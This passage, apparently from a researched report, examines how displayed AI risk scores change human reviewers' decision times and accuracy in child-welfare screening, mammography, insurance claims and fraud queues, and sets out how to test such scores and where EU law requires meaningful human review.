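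If effects do fade, short experiments will overstate them. Suppose, with invented figures, that a score reduces investigations of low-risk families by nine percentage points for three months and by one point for the next 21. A three-month trial would show a nine-point effect, but the two-year average would be two points. Other effects might grow. Reviewers could get faster as they learn to use a score, or check less as they get used to it being right. Laboratory sessions are too short to show which of these changes would happen in a working queue.

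### Decision times

The hotline evidence is mainly about outcomes and over-reliance, not speed. De-Arteaga and colleagues report no decision times. Cheng and Chouldechova say that workers take 25 to 35 minutes on average to handle a call and complete the report, but their analysis starts after the tool was introduced, so it cannot show whether the tool changed that time. Allegheny's workers see the score only after entering the details of the report, when much of the work is already done.

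Haim and Vaithianathan had timestamps but did not trust them. Eiermann and colleagues timed each discussion, but their main findings are about what workers said. Baron and colleagues do not mention time in their abstract.

Grimon and Mills listed time per team decision as a main outcome, wherever the timestamps were reliable, in the AEA RCT Registry, where economists record their plans for experiments. The score did not significantly change how long teams spent on a report or how often they spent 15 minutes or more. Grimon and Mills also mention that Fitzpatrick and others found a small reduction in discussion time in a trial at another agency.

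The Colorado teams may have used the time they saved on looking up family history to discuss the new allegation. If so, the score led to better decisions rather than faster ones. The reduction in harm came almost entirely from reports that teams discussed for at least 15 minutes, which are the discussions a manager trying to save time would most want to shorten. However, the difference in harm reduction between these and shorter discussions is significant only at the 10% level.

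## Reading times in breast-cancer screening

Like a fraud queue, breast screening involves many cases, few of which are what reviewers are looking for. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) followed 461,818 women across 12 German screening sites, where screening detected cancer in about six of every 1,000. Radiologists at these sites interpret hundreds of images a week. Software can time each reading, and biopsies show which suspicions were right. Doctors also diagnose many missed cancers later, between screening rounds; these are called interval cancers.

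Unlike fraud review or moderation, reading the images in a mammogram depends more on trained perception than on gathering facts from several screens. In many programmes, two radiologists read every examination. Radiologists see the full range of cases, most of them plainly harmless, whereas fraud analysts mainly see payments the model is unsure about. A score therefore has more chances to save time in screening than in a review band of uncertain cases.

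(What fraud researchers call recall, radiologists call sensitivity. To them, a recall is an invitation to come back for more tests.)

### Fewer readings or faster readings

A screening programme can show radiologists a risk score in the hope that they finish sooner. It can also use the score to decide how many radiologists read each examination, which saves labour even if they all read as before. The best-known labour savings come from this second use, but only a displayed score can change a reader's pace or judgement.

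The main example is MASAI, a Swedish randomised trial in which software scored each examination from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations scoring 1 to 9 and two read those scoring 10, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*. The position paper *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* puts the cut in reading workload at 44%. For 1,000 women, standard double reading takes 2,000 readings. A 44% cut leaves 1,120, equivalent to two readers for 120 women's examinations and one for the other 880.

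The final results cover almost 106,000 women. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it. The ratio of the two rates is 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18), so a large increase in missed cancers is unlikely, but the trial does not establish a fall. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without it (p = 0.031). Specificity, the share of women without cancer whom screening clears, was 98.5% in both groups.

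The trial is strong evidence for routing, but the saving would be the same even if each reading took as long as before. The software also marked suspicious findings for the radiologists, so the trial cannot show how much of the gain in sensitivity came from the marks. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (2026), an evaluation of Google's system in Britain's National Health Service, reports a 32% cut in reading time. That saving also comes from routing, in a simulation where the AI replaces the second reader.

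### Reading times in the German study

PRAIM, the study by Eisemann and colleagues, timed radiologists who could see the software's assessment of an examination. The software turned an internal score into two signals. It tagged the least suspicious examinations "normal" in the radiologist's worklist. For the most suspicious ones, it gave no signal unless a radiologist judged the images harmless. It then showed an alert, called the safety net, that marked the suspicious area and prompted the radiologist to reconsider.

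Radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on examinations tagged normal, 30 seconds on those with neither signal and 99 seconds on those in the safety-net category. The average was 39 seconds for normal-tagged examinations and 67 seconds for all the others, a difference of 43%.

After adjusting for differences between the groups, Eisemann and colleagues estimate that radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with the AI viewer and 5.7 without it, an increase of 17.6% (95% confidence interval from 5.7% to 30.8%). Radiologists called back 37.4 women per 1,000 with the viewer and 38.3 without it, a difference that could be due to chance.

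The safety net probably accounts for much of the increase. Its alert appeared in 2,233 of the 260,739 examinations in the AI group, and radiologists changed their assessment in 1,077 (48%). Those changes led to 541 women being called back and 204 cancer diagnoses. Eisemann and colleagues say radiologists would otherwise have missed these cancers, though the second reader might have caught some.

The veterinary radiologists who judged before seeing advice almost never changed their decisions, but an alert that appears in fewer than one examination in 100 and points to a possible cancer seems much harder to dismiss. The alert also adds little reading time overall. The software put 1.5% of examinations in the safety-net category, so an extra 70 seconds on each would add about one second to the average reading.

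### Easier cases or the mark itself?

The 43% difference compares different examinations, so it doesn't measure time saved. The software tagged examinations as normal when they looked harmless, and radiologists would probably have read those faster than the others even without the tag. The software also classified the control group's examinations, so timing those readings would have shown how much of the difference was due to the tag, but Eisemann and colleagues could not record reading times in the older viewers.

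Radiologists also chose the viewer for each examination, and they could see the tag in the worklist before choosing. Some read all the normal-tagged examinations in the AI viewer, which had a separate list for reading them quickly, and then switched to their usual software for the rest. For part of the study the AI viewer lacked synchronised zoom, which helps with suspicious images, so the harder readings done in it may have taken longer.

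Even if the tag itself shortened readings, radiologists may have been right to read normal-tagged examinations faster. Across both groups, they found 45 cancers among 262,055 such examinations, or about one in 5,800, compared with one in 160 among all examinations. A radiologist who knows these rates has good reason to begin with a strong expectation that a normal-tagged examination is normal.

If radiologists had stopped looking properly at tagged examinations, they should also have referred fewer of them to a consensus conference, where radiologists discuss any examination that one reader finds suspicious. PRAIM's published counts allow a rough check of this.

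| Per 1,000 examinations classed as normal | AI viewer used by at least one reader | Older viewers only |
|---|---|---|
| Sent to a consensus conference | 51.9 | 50.9 |
| Woman called back | 12.3 | 10.8 |
| Cancer found | 0.13 | 0.23 |

Radiologists using the AI viewer referred tagged examinations just as often as those without it, so they were not simply clearing them because of the tag. Eisemann and colleagues suggest that the tag might prevent false alarms through automation bias, but the share of women called back did not fall in these unadjusted counts.

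The last row is more worrying because, at the older viewers' rate, the AI group would have had about 36 cancers among its normal-tagged examinations instead of 20. The difference is of borderline statistical significance, and the choice of viewer could have caused it. A radiologist who noticed something odd in a tagged examination had a reason to switch to her usual software, which would put the cancer in the control group. The 16 cancers possibly missed are also few compared with the 204 diagnosed after safety-net alerts. Cancers that both readers missed will appear only in the follow-up, which Eisemann and colleagues expect to take two to three years.

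Normal-tagged examinations made up 59% of the AI group but, at the average times above, took only 46% of its reading time. A programme that stopped reading them would therefore reduce its reading time by less than it reduced the number of examinations read. MASAI's 44% probably also overstates the time saved, because the examinations that no longer had a second reader were the less suspicious ones.

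### The same images with and without AI

Controlled experiments avoid PRAIM's problem by having radiologists read comparable images with and without AI, and they have found no time saving. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, Gommers, Verboom and colleagues (2025) asked 12 breast-screening radiologists to read mammograms from 150 women, half of which showed cancer. The AI scored suspicious regions from 1 to 100. Readings took an average of 29.4 seconds without it and 30.8 with it, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.33). The AI improved discrimination, raising the area under the curve from 0.93 to 0.97.

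A much larger experiment used chest X-rays. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues recruited 227 radiologists and varied whether they saw the patient's clinical history and whether they saw an AI's estimated probability for each condition, which is close to the numeric risk score in a fraud queue. The AI slowed them by about 4%, or seven seconds on an average reading of 2.79 minutes, a smaller slowdown than in the lending trial. Most of the radiologists worked through companies that paid them per case, so they had a reason to use the AI to finish sooner if they could.

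The AI did not make radiologists more accurate on average either, although it was more accurate than 78% of them and they moved their estimates towards its predictions. Agarwal and colleagues measured accuracy against the pooled opinion of five chest specialists, because many of these conditions have no definitive test. Radiologists became more accurate when the AI gave a condition a very low probability, but less accurate when it gave a probability in the middle of the range. Most cases in a review band fall in that middle range.

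Agarwal and colleagues trace the harm to two mistakes in how radiologists combined the AI's estimate with their own. The radiologists gave the AI too little weight, which alone would only have made it less useful. They also treated its estimate as independent of their reading, although both came from the same X-ray. In the researchers' model, this double counting can turn a correct decision into a wrong one. The researchers calculate that most cases should go either to the AI alone or to a radiologist without it.

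Records from ordinary practice can suggest much larger time savings. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (2026) examines scans for blood clots in the lungs, where radiologists could hover over an icon to view the AI's result. When the AI had flagged a clot, radiologists who looked at its result finished their reports an average of 25.7 minutes sooner. But the median saving was only 1.4 minutes, and at least a quarter of the comparisons showed a delay of three minutes or more. Time to a finished report includes interruptions and other work, and a few reports left open for hours can greatly raise the average. Radiologists also chose when to look at the AI's result, so the cases in which they looked may have differed from the others.

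Published reviews do not settle how a displayed risk score affects reading time. *Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of AI-Assisted Mammography and the Systemic Immune-Inflammation Index* (2025) states that AI cuts radiologists' reading time by 17% to 91%. This range looks like a copying error, because another review, *Screening Mammography and Artificial Intelligence* (2025), gives the same two percentages for the share of normal mammograms that AI systems correctly identified when sorting cases. That share indicates how many readings a programme might avoid, but the time per reading could stay the same. No meta-analysis from 2025 or 2026 appears to pool timed readings of mammograms with and without a displayed score.

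### Where radiologists look

Radiologists can search differently with AI even when their reading times don't change. Gommers, Verboom and colleagues used eye tracking and found that radiologists looked closely at 9.5% of the breast area with the AI, compared with 11.1% without it. They spent 5.4 seconds on the region containing the cancer with the AI and 4.4 seconds without it. The researchers call this a more efficient search, and the radiologists' better accuracy supports that interpretation. But the radiologists also deliberated less, since they examined less of the image. This did no harm on average because the AI usually pointed to the right place.

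*Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026), a study from Nottingham, examined how readers perform when the AI marks the wrong place or nothing. Ten experienced screening readers judged 60 examinations without AI and again six weeks later with it. The researchers deliberately included 14 cancers that the AI had missed. On those, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it, or from ten cancers found to between five and six.

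The eye-tracking results changed far less. On the missed cancers, readers made 0.47 fixations (moments when the gaze rests on one spot) per second without the AI and 0.44 with it, a fall of 6%. Fixations also became slightly shorter, from 0.56 seconds to 0.54. The study's abstract, by Taib and colleagues, reports this for healthy women whom the AI had wrongly flagged, but AuntMinnie's article on the study, *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* (2026), reports it for the missed cancers.

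Such a small change in search is unlikely to explain the loss of nearly half the detected cancers by itself. Anchoring may also have contributed, if readers looked at a cancer but dismissed it because the AI had not marked it. Fixations per second do not show whether readers looked at the cancer, so these figures cannot distinguish anchoring from reduced search.

Readers also raised fewer false alarms with the AI. On the 14 examinations with false marks, they wrongly judged 61% suspicious with the AI and 79% without it. The AI displayed a score beside each mark, and low scores may have reassured them. In an example shown by AuntMinnie, six of the ten readers marked a suspicious area on a healthy woman's mammogram without the AI, but only two did when the AI showed marks scored at 35% and 10%. The fall in false alarms and the extra missed cancers are consistent with readers becoming more reluctant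 to call women back in general.

The median reading time in the Nottingham study rose from 25 seconds when the AI showed no marks to 34 seconds when it showed four or more. Readers may have needed time to check each mark, or images with many marks may have been harder to read even without them.

Half the women in one eye-tracking study and two-thirds in the other had cancer, far more than in normal screening. Jeremy Wolfe, a Harvard professor of ophthalmology and radiology, points out in Diagnostic Imaging (2025) that people are more likely to miss a target when targets are rare. Radiologists who expect cancer in half of examinations may search harder, with or without AI, than those who expect it in one in 160.

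### Wrong ratings and experience

Experience gives radiologists some protection from wrong AI advice. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. A supposed AI suggested a category for each mammogram. The first ten suggestions were correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

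| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the suggestion was right, experience made almost no difference to radiologists' accuracy. When it was wrong, very experienced radiologists were right more than twice as often as inexperienced ones, but still made mistakes on over half of those mammograms. Copying every suggestion would have been right on 70% of the 40 later mammograms. If the radiologists' accuracy rates apply to those 40, inexperienced radiologists were right on about 62% and very experienced ones on about 71%.

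The gap between the two columns overstates the harm from wrong suggestions because it compares bad advice with good advice. Every mammogram came with a suggestion, and radiologists working alone might have scored somewhere in between. The run of ten correct suggestions also gave the radiologists in the study a reason to trust the system. Dratsch and colleagues reported ratings and confidence, not reading times, so their results cannot show whether the radiologists who followed wrong suggestions also read fastest.

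*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025), a smaller experiment on brain scans, does include unaided readings. Inexperienced readers rated scans without an aneurysm as unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings when they worked alone, but in only 7 of 30 when the AI had wrongly marked something. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings in both conditions. With only ten scans and three readers in each group, this is weak evidence that wrong AI results don't affect experts, and they clearly did affect the very experienced radiologists in Dratsch and colleagues' study.

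Asking radiologists to judge first may not protect them from wrong AI advice either. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* reports an experiment by Pesapane and colleagues in which radiologists followed deliberately wrong AI advice in 36.1% of cases when they saw it first. When they saw it only after making their own assessment, they switched from a correct judgement to the wrong one in 33.9%. Heatmaps showing which parts of the image had influenced the AI roughly halved both rates, perhaps because radiologists could see that the AI was relying on the wrong area.

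## Testing a speed gain in a working review queue

Most review software records when a reviewer opens a case, when she decides it and what she decides. Managers who add a risk score can therefore see within days whether decision time has fallen and how often reviewers agree with the score, but they can't tell from either figure why reviewers got faster.

Two teams can override the score equally often, as in the invented lending example, but one team's overrides may mostly correct the score's mistakes while the other's mostly introduce new ones. If the teams also take the same time to decide, nobody can tell which is more accurate until the outcomes are known.

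Records of which screens a reviewer opens are more useful, because managers can use them to check whether she gathers less evidence once a score appears. Managers can also use logs to detect anchoring when the display has an arbitrary cut-off, as with the veterinary radiologists' red flags, or when a fault produces wrong scores, as happened in Allegheny County.

Before-and-after comparisons are harder to trust. If simple cases take 30 seconds and hard ones 90, and each makes up half the queue, the average is 60 seconds. After a company introduces a score, the average might fall to 45. But if simple cases now make up 70% of the queue, that change alone would have cut the average to 48 seconds, so only three of the 15 seconds saved come from faster reviewing. New staff, practice and hourly targets can also distort the comparison, as can a better model that decides more of the easy cases automatically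 and leaves reviewers with the slow ones.

### Claims signed off in 1.2 seconds

Sometimes decision times are so short that nobody can have read the case. ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported in March 2023 that doctors at the American health insurer Cigna had denied more than 300,000 payment requests in two months of 2022. According to internal documents, the doctors spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each, which comes to about 100 hours in total.

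PxDx, the system behind the denials, compares each claim with a list of the tests and procedures that Cigna accepts for each diagnosis, rather than giving it a risk score. If a claim does not match, the system marks it for denial, and a doctor signs the denials in batches. Former Cigna doctors said they signed them without opening patients' files, and one said that 50 denials took ten seconds. Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said the system speeds up payment for routine screenings and denied that its doctors reject requests without examining them.

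If the documents are accurate, the doctors signed the denials without judging individual patients' cases. But the documents do not show how many denials were wrong, because an accurate list could produce correct denials without a doctor. ProPublica describes one patient whose vitamin D test an outside reviewer later found medically necessary, but one case cannot establish an error rate. Appeals would not establish one either, because Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal, which would leave about 285,000 of 300,000 denials without a second review.

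Cigna's average review time would also be a poor measure of how its doctors' work changed. A traditional medical review could cost a few hundred dollars, so the company had paid many cheap claims without one. In 2014, it was paying every claim for a certain nerve test without looking at the file. It estimated that adding the test to the PxDx list would lead to 17,800 denials a year and save $2.4 million, or about $135 per denial. Once on the list, such claims count as reviews lasting about a second, so the average falls even if doctors spend as long as before on their other cases.

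Patients sued Cigna in July 2023. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025) gives the 1.2 seconds as an allegation, which the judge had to accept as true at that stage. The judge also found that PxDx had not reviewed the claims of three of the six named plaintiffs. In its answer to the complaint, Cigna (2025) denies that PxDx is an "algorithm". The parties' *Joint Stipulation* (2026) gives a trial date of 30 November 2027. Hoff's *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs have asked to represent three million people.

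### An automated queue that slowed down

Automation can also slow a queue, as Ferreira and Cermeño León (2026) found in *Automated Assignment and Bureaucrat Productivity*. The trial took place at Peru's environmental enforcement agency, where legal analysts decide whether to penalise companies that may have broken environmental rules. It tested ways of assigning cases, and no analyst saw a risk score. Managers assigned cases to 39 analysts, and an algorithm assigned them to another 56. The algorithm accounted for each case's complexity, legal deadline and expected working time, and spread the work evenly.

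By the end of 2023, analysts had finished 44.1% of the cases that managers assigned and 37.8% of those that the algorithm assigned. (The paper's text gives 40.4% for the managers' cases, but its tables show that this is the average for both groups.) After adjusting for differences between analysts and cases, Ferreira and Cermeño León estimate that the algorithm lowered the share of cases finished on time by 5.0 percentage points (p = 0.07). Adjusting only for economic sector gives a drop of 4.3 points with a standard error of 4.5, so the evidence for a slowdown is not strong.

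Managers seem to have known which analysts could handle difficult work. Experienced analysts were 15 percentage points more likely than others to receive a complex case when managers assigned the work, but only three points more likely when the algorithm did. Most of the loss in timely completion came from complex cases, although that result is significant only at the 10% level. The gap in timely completion between the two groups widened over several months, so a test lasting a few weeks might have missed it.

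The trial may make managers look better than they normally are. They had fewer analysts than usual to assign cases to, so they had more time to think about each assignment. The agency also dropped seven of the 46 lists in the managers' group before handing them out, but only two of the algorithm's 58.

A company that introduces a risk score may at the same time change which reviewers get which cases, or in what order. To measure the effect of displaying the score, it has to assign and order cases the same way for everyone in the test.

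### Designing the test

The company then needs to choose at random which reviews include the score. Three groups are enough to answer most of the important questions.

| Group | What the reviewer sees | What the group is for |
|---|---|---|
| No score | The case evidence | Shows how long reviewers take and how many errors they make without help |
| Score from the start | The evidence and the score | Shows the full effect on time and errors |
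| Score after a first judgement | The evidence, then the score once she has recorded a decision | Shows which decisions the score changes, and whether for better or worse |

The third group cannot replace the first, because reviewers who expect a score may prepare a case differently, as BancaMia's committees seem to have done, and people tend to keep a decision they have already recorded. The third group is useful for separating errors the score corrects from errors it introduces. It can be smaller than the others if the company mainly wants to understand how reviewers use the score.

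Before starting, the company should decide how long the test will run, which results matter most and how large a loss of accuracy it would accept. It should also keep the model, the review band and the hourly targets unchanged until the test ends. Reviewers need time to get used to each display. The merchant's fraud analysts told Amarasinghe and colleagues that they normally receive periodic feedback, including examples of payments they got wrong, but received none during the experiment. The researchers suggest letting analysts train with each display and giving them a performance review before measuring their decisions.

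The company then needs to find out which decisions were right. Chargebacks can't show whether a rejection was correct, because rejected payments don't produce them. A senior analyst should therefore investigate a random sample of payments from every group without knowing the score, the group or the first analyst's decision. If she sees the score, she may make the same mistake as the person she is checking. Checking only overrides would miss the errors that reviewers make by following the score.

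These checks need not take very long. The merchant's analysts reject roughly 200 of every 1,000 payments. Investigating all of them at ten minutes each would take 33 hours. Investigating one in four would take about eight hours, and each fraud found would count as four. The company should also check some approved payments, because cardholders do not dispute every fraud. Sampling makes the results less precise, so the company needs more reviews to reach the same certainty.

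The company needs to report errors separately for cases where the score is misleading. In the merchant's band of 500 to 617, these might be frauds that score below 540 and harmless payments that score above 580. The company has to set these limits in advance so that it can't choose the ones that make the results look best. Some extra errors on these cases are normal even when reviewers give the score the right weight, so the company also has to check whether improvements on the other cases make up for them, both in number of errors and in money.

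The company should report decision time both with and without the time senior analysts spend on escalated cases. Amarasinghe and colleagues had to assume 600 seconds per escalation, but the company can measure the actual time in a working queue. It should also record how often the senior analysts are right, because a speed gain isn't worthwhile if reviewers escalate fewer of the cases that senior analysts would have corrected.

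Reviewers who check less will open fewer screens, while those who anchor on the score may open as many as before but rarely override it. Either pattern can occur even if the score is useful evidence, so a test may show that the score both helps reviewers and makes them less careful.

### When one case affects the next

The simplest design randomly selects which payments show a score, so each analyst sees scores on some payments and not on others. It works with a small team because it compares each analyst with herself. But it assumes that seeing a score on one payment does not affect how she handles another, which statisticians call the stable unit treatment value assumption.

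This assumption can fail if reviewers learn from the scores, as may have happened at BancaMia, where committees seemed to apply what they had learned from the scores to unscored applications. If an analyst does the same, her unscored reviews also become faster, the difference between the groups shrinks, and the company wrongly concludes that the score has little effect.

Raji and Liu (2025), in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, show that the problem can also arise when earlier cases change how much a person relies on a score. In one of their models, a judge follows the score more often if she sees it more often. As an invented example, suppose an analyst who always followed the score would reject ten percentage points more payments than she does alone. If every payment has a score, she follows it in 60% of the cases where she disagrees with it,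 and her rejection rate rises by six points. If a test gives scores to only half the payments, she follows them in 40% of those cases, and her rejection rate on the scored payments rises by four points. The test would therefore miss a third of the effect of introducing the score everywhere.

A test that shows half the scores can also overstate the effect of showing them all. In a second model, this happens because a judge can respond to only a limited number of high-risk cases and follows the score less as they accumulate. In a third model, she loses trust in the score as she sees it make mistakes, but this requires prompt feedback, which fraud analysts often lack.

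These models describe how people might behave. Raji and Liu simulated the consequences rather than observing the behaviour, using data from a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, in which one judge saw a risk score only on even-numbered cases. For one group of defendants, the estimated effect changed by up to ten times depending on how the simulation distributed the scores among judges. The trial's researchers had found no significant sign that one case affected another. Raji and Liu argue that the researchers' check could detect only effects that depend on the order of cases, and would miss a general change in attitude from seeing the score half the time.

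Reviewers can also finish some cases sooner by putting off others. In the Peruvian trial, Ferreira and Cermeño León randomly assigned suggested completion dates to some cases, and analysts were about four percentage points more likely to finish those on time. The analysts may have done the dated cases first, finishing more of them and fewer of the others without completing more cases overall. The same could happen in a review queue if analysts can choose the order and prefer payments with a score.

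The company can avoid most of these problems by randomizing analysts instead of payments, so that each analyst either always sees the score or never does. Amarasinghe and colleagues call this the ideal design, but one of their three analysts was much faster than the other two, so the result could have depended mainly on which group that analyst was assigned to.

A larger team can combine the two designs by giving some analysts no scores, some scores on half their payments and the rest scores on everything. If analysts who see scores on half their payments review the unscored half as quickly and accurately as analysts who see no scores, spillover between cases is probably small. The company can then rely more on comparisons within each analyst, which are more precise. Analysts should not share tips about the score during the test, but this is hard to prevent when they sit next to each other.

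### Why "no significant difference" is not enough

In the 2022 fraud experiment, recall was about 49% with and without the score, but this doesn't establish that the score had no effect on recall. A significance test only measures how surprising the results would be if there were no effect, and with few frauds, even a large effect can fail to reach statistical significance.

A group of 500 reviews with a 15% base rate of fraud contains about 75 frauds. When two such groups are compared, the 90% interval for the change in recall is roughly plus or minus 13 percentage points. If the score lowered recall by five points, a test of this size would show no significant difference about nine times in ten.

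To claim that recall has not become worse, a company has to choose the largest fall it would accept and then show that the true fall is probably smaller. Statisticians call this a non-inferiority test. The number of frauds needed in each group is

n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × 2p(1 − p) / d²

where p is the expected recall in both groups and d is the fall to rule out. The value 1.645 belongs to a one-sided 5% test, which limits to 5% the chance of accepting the score when recall has really fallen by d. The value 0.842 gives 80% power, meaning that the test will succeed 80% of the time if recall has not changed. With a recall of 49% and a limit of five points, the formula gives about 1,240 frauds.

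| Fall in recall to rule out | Frauds per group | Reviews per group at a 15% base rate |
|---|---|---|
| 3 points | 3,430 | 22,900 |
| 5 points | 1,240 | 8,200 |
| 10 points | 310 | 2,100 |
| 20 points | 77 | 515 |

The 2022 experiment was therefore large enough to rule out a fall in recall of about 20 points with reasonable reliability, but not a fall of five. If the score actually lowers recall by two points, the company needs about 3,400 frauds per group to rule out a fall of five, instead of 1,240.

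A busy queue can supply enough cases. Amarasinghe and colleagues' data cover 231,362 payments over eight weeks. Even if only 14.7% fell in the review band, that would be about 34,000, enough for three groups of 8,200. Speed is much easier to measure than recall because every review produces a decision time, while only about one in seven provides any information about recall. A company can therefore be sure that its reviewers are faster long before it knows whether they are missing more fraud.

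A limit of five points may also be too generous. In 1,000 payments, a five-point fall in recall means 7.5 more missed frauds, which would cost $2,250 if each payment were worth $100 and each missed fraud cost three times its value. Saving 28 seconds per payment, as in the 2022 experiment, would free less than eight hours, worth about $230 at a hypothetical wage of $30 an hour. That offsets a fall in recall of only half a percentage point, unless wrongly rejecting fewer customers makes up the difference. Ruling out a fall that small would take more than 800,000 reviews per group. Few companies could run a test that large, so most would have to combine a less precise estimate of recall with evidence about how reviewers handle cases where the score is wrong.

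Assigning analysts rather than payments to the groups requires an even larger sample, because the groups may differ in skill from the start. Suppose analysts' recall rates vary with a standard deviation of seven points, and each analyst reviews about 410 payments. Ruling out a five-point fall in recall would then take about 45 analysts per group, compared with 20 if all analysts were equally skilled. With fewer than about 25 per group, no number of payments would be enough, because reviewing more payments does not reduce the differences in skill between analysts.

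The same caution applies to the quality of decisions in the Peruvian trial. Ferreira and Cermeño León estimate the algorithm's effect on the share of cases that companies appealed at 0.0 percentage points, with a standard error of 2.9, so the 90% interval runs from a fall of nearly five points to a rise of the same size. They suggest in the introduction that quality was unaffected, but in the results section they claim only that a large decline is unlikely.

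### When the law treats a review as human

The law can require a person to do more than confirm a computer's output. The patients suing Cigna rely partly on a California law under which only a licensed physician competent to evaluate the clinical issues may deny care based on medical necessity. Courthouse News reports that the judge let claims of breach of fiduciary duty and unfair competition proceed because Cigna's own rules call for a doctor to evaluate the need for care. The court has not yet decided whether signing denials in batches was lawful.

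The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. In December 2023 the Court of Justice applied this rule to SCHUFA, a German credit agency that sends lenders a score for how likely a person is to repay. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving her score. The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to lend. Otherwise, companies could escape the rule by having one firm calculate the score and another issue the refusal.

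The judgment does not specify how often a lender must follow a score to count as drawing strongly on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score almost always led banks to refuse a loan. Decisions that usually match the score could therefore count against a lender, even though the match may only mean that the score is accurate. Records showing that reviewers examine other evidence and correct wrong scores would presumably help the lender. It is less clear how the judgment applies to a company that calculates a score for its own reviewers, because SCHUFA and the lender were separate businesses.

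Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, which covers human oversight and automation bias, sets no minimum review time or override rate, so a company could give reviewers an override button and appropriate training without knowing whether they catch wrong scores. An amending law that came into force in July 2026 postponed the requirements for the Act's listed high-risk uses, including credit scoring, until 2 December 2027.

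The list covers systems that assess whether individuals are creditworthy, but not systems that detect financial fraud. A bank that shows loan officers a credit score will therefore have to comply with Article 14, which probably would not apply to the merchant's fraud score. The data-protection rule has no general exception for fraud, although it lets national or EU law authorise automated decisions to detect fraud. It would apply to the merchant only if rejecting a payment affected the customer seriously enough, which is doubtful for an ordinary online purchase if she can use another card.
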